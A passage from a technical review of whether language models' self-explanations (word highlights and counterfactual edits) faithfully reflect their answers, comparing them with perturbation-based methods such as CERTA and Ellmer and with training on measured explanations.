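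CERTA's perfect validity is less impressive than it seems because the method keeps changing a record until the answer flips, so any edit it returns has already passed the test. A model that writes one edit and stops does not check whether the edit works. The comparison therefore shows the value of checking edits against the model more than any other merit of CERTA's method. CERTA's scores have a similar advantage because they come from observing which changes flip the answer.

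The deletion scores also have weaknesses. A model that has lost most of a record may well answer "no match" whichever words were removed. If it did this for every pair, its F1 score would be zero, and the explanation would look excellent. The perturbation methods' lower scores show that better rankings existed, but Teofili and colleagues' comparison doesn't include random rankings, so it doesn't show how far the models' own rankings were above chance.

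F1 also measures whether the model's answer is right, not whether the answer has changed, which affects how to interpret the results for wrong answers. With the plain prompt, Claude's deletion score was 0.47 lower (better) when its answer was correct than when it was wrong, and the gap was 0.48 with step-by-step reasoning. For ChatGPT-5 and Llama, the gap was at most 0.05. Taken at face value, these results mean Claude's highlights are less faithful when its answer is wrong, which is when someone debugging the model needs them most.

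But if Teofili and colleagues used the same measure for wrong answers, it may have made faithful highlights look unfaithful. Suppose Claude wrongly says that two cameras match and correctly names the words that misled it. Removing those words could correct the answer, which would raise accuracy and make the deletion score worse. Measuring how often the answer changed, as the validity test does, would avoid this problem. For Claude's edits, the validity gap between right and wrong answers was much smaller. Validity was 12 points lower for correct answers with the plain prompt, but 11–13 points higher with the other two.

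### How often highlights and edits agree

Explanations of the same answer disagreed even when they were of the same kind. Teofili and colleagues ranked the fields by the average score of the words in each and compared this ranking with the one the model gave directly. Kendall's tau was usually below 0.2 and did not exceed 0.38 on any dataset.

Averaging probably accounts for some of this. If the model number in a ten-word product title scores 0.8 and the other words score 0, the title averages 0.08. A one-word brand field with a score of 0.2 would then rank above it, even though the model had identified the right word. Edits agreed somewhat better across the two levels, with average similarities of 0.24–0.60.

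To compare scores with edits, Teofili and colleagues used two measures. The first is the share of the total score that belongs to the features the edit changed:

score share = (sum of the scores of the edited features) / (sum of all scores)

The second is the share of edited features that are among the k highest-scoring ones:

top-k overlap = (number of edited features in the top k) / (number of edited features)

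In the camera example, suppose "D850" scores 0.8, "D750" scores 0.6, "full-frame" scores 0.1 and the other words score zero. An edit that changes only "D850" has a score share of 0.8/1.5, or 53%, and a top-k overlap of 100%. The two explanations agree as well as could be expected, but the score share is well below 100% because changing either model name is enough.

Agreement at word level was very low. For all three models and all three prompts, an average of 0% to 5% of the edited words were among those the model had ranked highest (the top-k overlap), and the score share averaged 3% to 25%.

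A low overlap can mean that the model edited the wrong words or that it edited too many, because the overlap is divided by the number of words changed. If k is 5 and the model rewrites 50 words, including all five that it called important, the overlap is only 10%. Kalyvas and colleagues also divide by the number of changes when they compare edits with human rationales. They chose this because edits are supposed to be small, and a measure of how much evidence an edit covers would reward large ones.

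If two records contain 100 words between them, a word picked at random has a 5% chance of being in the top five. For records of about that length, an overlap of 0–5% would be no higher than expected if the model chose its edits without regard to its scores.

The field-level figures are higher but harder to use, because the study's text and figure contradict each other. In the text, agreement is low for ChatGPT-5 and higher for Claude, but the figure shows score shares of 72–78% for ChatGPT-5 and only 28–43% for Claude. The text also reports that worked examples improved agreement for Claude and reduced it for ChatGPT-5, while the figure shows the opposite. Swapping the two models' names in either the text or the figure would resolve the contradictions, but it's impossible to tell which is wrong. Llama's results aren't affected. Its top-k overlap was 1–2% with two of the prompts and 45% with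 worked examples, which may mean that it copied the pattern in the examples.

The two explanations can both be correct and still involve different words, so the word-level figures don't show that at least one is usually false. CERTA gets both its scores and its edits from the model's answers to altered records, yet at word level its top-k overlap was only 6–10% and its score share 14–29%. Its scores reflect how often changing a feature was necessary for a flip, while its edits are sets of changes that were sufficient for one.

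CERTA's agreement was much higher for whole fields, with an overlap of 53–76%. CERTA tests the model, and its results show that much closer agreement is possible, so Llama's overlap of 1–2% with two of the prompts is more suspicious than the low figures for words. The disagreement still doesn't show whether the scores or the edits are wrong.

Agreement between the two explanations wouldn't show that they are correct either. In the Voss case, the highlight and the edit from "dull" to "gripping" both pick out the word "dull", but the director's name produced the label.

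## Ways to make each kind more reliable

CERTA's edits always worked because the method had tested them. A tester can run the same check on a model's own edits and discard those that fail. Highlights are harder to make reliable because they have no equally simple check.

### Trying several edits and keeping one that works

In *Mind the Gap*, Randl and colleagues found valid edits by sampling several candidates at high temperature and checking whether each one changed the model's answer. At temperature 0, a model would normally write the same edit every time, so retrying would not help if, for example, replacing "salmonella" with "e. coli" had left the class unchanged.

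Randl and colleagues also introduce a formula for estimating how many tries a valid edit will take. One can derive a simple version from elementary probability. If each try works with probability v, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n tries works is 1 − (1 − v)ⁿ. To make that chance at least c, one needs

n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − v)

For example, Llama 3 8B's edits to food recalls had a validity of v = 0.29 in the 2024 experiment. At that rate, eight tries give a 93.5% chance of at least one valid edit, and nine give 95.4%. Someone who stops at the first valid edit will need between three and four tries on average.

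This estimate is probably too optimistic, because tries on the same input aren't independent. A model that replaces "salmonella" on one try may keep replacing it with other bacteria on later tries. Some inputs are also harder than others. Suppose each try has a 50% chance of success for half the titles and 8% for the other half. The average is still 29%, but at least one of nine tries succeeds for only about 76% of titles. It is safer to run nine tries on each of a sample of real inputs and count how often at least one works.

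The method was on average 16 times faster than SHAP in the experiments of Randl and colleagues. This ratio will vary, because SHAP generally takes longer on longer texts, while the time to find a valid edit depends on how often the model fails to produce one. The two methods also produce different kinds of explanation, since SHAP gives word scores and this method gives an edited text.

If an edit comes from a search, the user can rely on it only because someone tested it. A valid edit found on the ninth try is weak evidence that the model can identify what drives its answers, since a program that replaced words at random would eventually flip the answer too. The share of edits that work on the first try is better evidence of this ability.

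Testing many edits also makes a false positive more likely. Suppose the model's answers are unstable, and an edit with no real effect has a 5% chance of seeming to flip the answer. Among nine such edits, the chance that at least one seems to work is 37%. The tester should therefore re-query the model several more times with any edit that passes. The check also doesn't favour small edits, so a tester who wants one can keep testing after the first success until several edits work, then choose the shortest.

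### Using the model's highlights to narrow a search

Perturbation methods did better than self-explanations at matching records, but every altered record costs another call to the model. Teofili and colleagues reduce this cost with a hybrid method called Ellmer, which uses the model's own highlights to decide which features are worth altering:

1. Ask the model to score the features using three prompts: a plain one, one that asks for step-by-step reasoning and one with worked examples.
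2. Take the k highest-scoring features from each response, where k is five for words and half the total for fields.
3. Keep the k features that appear most often across the three lists.
4. If their scores add up to less than 0.5, increase k until they reach it or no features are left to add.
5. Run a perturbation method that alters only the features kept.

Five words can be changed in 31 combinations, so a method could test all of them. A 59-word record has more than 500 quadrillion combinations, so any method can test only a tiny fraction of them.

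Teofili and colleagues ran Ellmer with each of the three perturbation methods from their main comparison. The next table gives average deletion scores, where lower is better. It includes only the two sets of results that don't duplicate another set in the published figures.

| Source of scores | ChatGPT-5, fields | Claude 4.6 Sonnet, words |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own explanation | 0.15–0.24 | 0.13–0.19 |
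| Lemon | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Ellmer with Lemon | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| CERTA | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Ellmer with CERTA | 0.03 | 0.05 |

For word-level edits, the average validity (%) was:

| Source of edits | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own explanation | 73–78 | 75–78 | 62–71 |
| Minun | 90 | 89 | 81 |
| Ellmer with Minun | 88 | 87 | 79 |
| CERTA | 100 | 100 | 100 |
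| Ellmer with CERTA | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Ellmer therefore keeps most of the advantage of a full search. How much it saves is less clear. The abstract gives a cost reduction of up to tenfold, but the results section gives a tenfold to hundredfold reduction in tokens.

Ellmer also did about equally well whether the model's answer was right or wrong, as did CERTA, but Claude's own highlights scored much worse when its answer was wrong. If the deletion score were the cause, CERTA's scores should have dropped too, so Claude's highlights may really be less faithful when it makes a mistake.

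The method's main weakness is that it can't find a feature the model leaves out. If all three prompts return "dull" for the Voss review and none returns the director's name, Ellmer won't test the name. The threshold in step 4 doesn't protect against this, because it uses the model's own scores, and a model can give "dull" a high score by mistake. Adding a few randomly chosen words to the search would give the method some chance of catching such an omission.

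A poor starting list can make explanations worse, as happened on the stress-test dataset, whose records are very long. With Claude's word-level explanations, Lemon had a deletion score of 0.15 (lower is better), but Ellmer with Lemon scored 0.23, no better than Claude's own explanations (0.21–0.23). CERTA's score similarly worsened from 0.05 to 0.13 when Ellmer restricted its search.

Teofili and colleagues don't report how Ellmer performs when it starts from five random words. Without that comparison, it's unclear how much of Ellmer's performance comes from the model's highlights and how much from the perturbation method that tests them.

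### Choosing which words to edit

Word importance measured outside the model can also guide an edit. An earlier method, FIZLE, asks a language model to list the important words and then use them to edit the text. But Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) found in *FitCF* that when Llama 3 8B listed important words for news articles, 64.5% of its lists included at least one word that wasn't in the article.

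Wang and colleagues instead used a separate BERT classifier, trained on the same task, to pick the important words. Their ZeroCF method measures each word's importance to BERT in four ways, including LIME and SHAP, and gives the top words to the language model. FitCF adds worked examples, which are ZeroCF edits that flipped BERT's answer. It uses ten examples for news articles and eight for film reviews.

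The table gives the share of edits (%) that flipped the language model's own answer. The ranges cover the four ways of measuring importance.

| Task | Model | FIZLE (model's own words) | ZeroCF (BERT's words) | FitCF (BERT's words and examples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | Llama 3 8B | 94 | 94–98 | 94–96 |
| News topics | Qwen 2.5 32B | 49 | 51–68 | 56–62 |
| News topics | Qwen 2.5 72B | 22 | 17–25 | 39–77 |
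| Film reviews | Llama 3 8B | 96 | 94–100 | 100 |
| Film reviews | Qwen 2.5 32B | 87 | 71–93 | 89–91 |
| Film reviews | Qwen 2.5 72B | 92 | 85–92 | 95–97 |

Replacing the model's words with BERT's helped a little on news, but the results for reviews were mixed. The number of examples made more difference. When Wang and colleagues halved it, the largest model's flip rate on news fell to 14–18%. Leaving out the important words instead lowered the flip rate by only 2–5 points for three of the four measures of importance, but by 35.5 points for the fourth, a simple gradient method.

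That gradient method also produced the table's 77% flip rate, but the number of word changes averaged 99% of the number of words in the original, so the model was practically writing new articles. With the other three measures, the edits were about a third as large and flipped the answer 39–45% of the time.

Wang and colleagues report a strong correlation between the faithfulness of the importance scores and the quality of the edits. But they ranked only four methods, and two random rankings of four items match perfectly about 4% of the time. They also tried several measures of faithfulness, which makes a perfect match on one of them less surprising.

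A bigger problem for explanation is that the important words are chosen using BERT, not the language model being explained. If the language model has learned to treat the name Harlan Voss as a negative sign and BERT hasn't, BERT will rank "dull" as important, and the language model will be told to edit a word that didn't affect its answer. This matters less when the edited texts are only wanted as training data. For explaining the language model, measuring importance on that model is better. Wang and colleagues say this is possible with other tools, though it takes many more calls.

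If the list of words comes from the model being explained, it is at least about that model and not another. Kalyvas and colleagues found that edits guided by such a list stayed closest to the original text in 15 of 20 combinations of model and task, but the lists did not consistently improve the flip rate. The edit still needs to be checked, whichever source the words come from.

### Training on measured explanations

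Doi and colleagues (December 2025) tried to improve the explanations themselves by training models on examples built from the models' own behaviour. They used the two sizes of Tulu-2 and three tasks: classifying the sentiment of social media posts, natural language inference, and classifying news titles by topic.

One study masked each word of a text in turn and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell. The word whose masking caused the largest fall became the basis of three explanations. For "I hate waking up early", the word list was "hate", and the redaction was the sentence with that word masked. For the counterfactual, the model was asked to fill the gap with a word that would make its second most likely answer very likely, which gave "I love waking up early".

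The researchers trained each model on 50,000 of these explanations and, to stop it forgetting other skills, 10,000 examples from its original training. They then tested whether masking or editing one word, as the explanation proposed, changed the model's answer. Each cell gives the pass rate (%) before and after training on the same task and kind of explanation.

| Model | Task | Word lists | Redactions | Counterfactuals |
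|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2 7B | Sentiment | 12 → 30 | 10 → 27 | 17 → 24 |
| Tulu-2 7B | Inference | 20 → 46 | 24 → 36 | 8 → 17 |
| Tulu-2 7B | News topics | 25 → 20 | 24 → 32 | 9 → 25 |
| Tulu-2 13B | Sentiment | 14 → 26 | 11 → 20 | 30 → 60 |
| Tulu-2 13B | Inference | 18 → 30 | 32 → 31 | 24 → 19 |
| Tulu-2 13B | News topics | 19 → 28 | 15 → 27 | 5 → 42 |

The pass rate rose in 15 of the 18 cases. Training the models on correct labels for the tasks mostly had little effect or made the explanations worse, so practice at classification doesn't explain the gains.

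A pass rate of 30% may be close to the best possible for a one-word list. The sentiment task has two labels, so if masking the most influential word doesn't change the answer, masking any other single word won't either. In a sample of 1,000 posts, masking the most influential word changed the 7B model's answer 34% of the time. The other posts may have been like the toy review, in which no single word was necessary for the label. Many lists therefore fail the test even though they name the right word.

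The gains from training carried over best for word lists. Training on one-word lists for sentiment also raised pass rates when the models could list any number of words, from 22% to 45% for the 7B model and from 23% to 44% for the 13B model. The 13B model's one-word lists also improved on the two tasks it hadn't trained on, by 7 points for inference and 4 for news. Redactions and counterfactuals did not reliably improve on new tasks.

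Doi and colleagues also report that training on one kind of explanation improved the others, but some of these comparisons rest on few usable outputs. After the 13B model was trained on word lists for sentiment, only 175 of its 5,000 redactions followed the instructions, down from 1,291. After it was trained on redactions for news, only 30 of its counterfactuals followed the instructions.

### Whether the trained models know themselves better

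A model's pass rate could rise because the model has learned to report what influences its answers, because it has learned which words usually matter, or because its answers have become easier to flip, and the pass rate alone can't show which.

Doi and colleagues address the second possibility by looking at the words in successful explanations. A model trained on sentiment picked words such as "hate" and "can't" from posts, but "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks" from news titles. They argue this may show a general ability rather than a fixed trick. But anyone asked for the most important word in a news title would probably choose similar words, so a model could do this by learning what typically matters to a classifier.

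A fairer test would swap the two models' explanations. If the 7B model's lists predict the 13B model's behaviour as well as the 13B model's own lists do, training has taught both something general about classifiers. Karvonen and colleagues found this pattern when they trained two small models on a different prediction task. Testing on influences that people wouldn't guess, such as the director's name, would also help.

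Training may also have changed the behaviour that the explanations were supposed to describe. Doi and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, yet training on word lists reduced accuracy on news topics from 75% to 53% for the 7B model and from 82% to 60% for the 13B model. The importance scores were measured on the models before training, so they may no longer have been correct for the trained models.

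The 13B model's sentiment counterfactuals give another reason for caution. Its training examples had flipped the original model's answer 44% of the time, but after training, its own edits flipped its answer 60% of the time. It may have found better replacement words than its examples contained. Its answers may also have become more sensitive to any change. Measuring how often masking or replacing random words flips the answer, before and after training, would help distinguish these possibilities.

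Finally, the pass rates before and after training cover different texts because Doi and colleagues scored only outputs that followed the instructions. For the 7B model's sentiment counterfactuals, the number scored rose from 529 to 4,215, and the pass rate among them rose from 17% to 24%. If unusable outputs count as failures, the pass rate rose from about 2% to 20%. A user would notice this larger improvement, but much of it comes from better instruction-following rather than better self-knowledge.

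### Cost, and what remains for highlights

The table compares the number of times each method calls the language model to explain one answer, after the model has given that answer.

| Method | Calls for one explanation | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One unchecked self-explanation | 1 | Both |
| Sampling and checking edits | 2 per try, so up to 18 for nine tries | Edits |
| Model's own words, then an edit | 2, plus 1 to check | Edits |
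| ZeroCF | 1, plus 1 to check and many calls to the much smaller BERT | Edits |
| FitCF | As for ZeroCF, plus about ten calls to prepare the examples once | Edits |
| Ellmer | 3, plus a narrowed search | Both |
| Trained model | 1, after about 700,000 to build the training data | Both |
| LIME with 5,000 altered copies | 5,000 | Highlights |

The figure for training assumes one call for each of about 13 words in a post, plus one for the whole post, over 50,000 posts. For the 7B model, Doi and colleagues needed about 21 hours on a single graphics processor to build the data and another eight to train. Training makes sense only for explaining far more than 50,000 answers, because measuring the words directly takes the same 14 calls per post and doesn't depend on the model having learned anything. Training also requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it to explain a closed model.

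Sampling and checking is hard to apply to highlights. A tester could sample several lists of the same length and keep the one with the highest comprehensiveness, but wouldn't know when to stop, since a score of 0.3 might be the best possible for one review and poor for another. The search might also select words whose removal merely confuses the model, the problem Hase and colleagues found with unfamiliar text. The tester could instead mask the words and check whether the model answers "unknown", which gives a clear pass or fail, but repeated sampling would then favour long lists.

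Ellmer and training are the two remedies here that work for highlights. For a short text, it may be simpler to ignore the model's list and mask every word in turn. A 13-word post takes 13 extra calls, fewer than nine tries at an edit would take. This works best when the model's probabilities are available, because many words will tie if only the labels are. Masking single words also misses pairs such as "dull" and "tedious", and testing every pair in a 13-word post takes another 78 calls.
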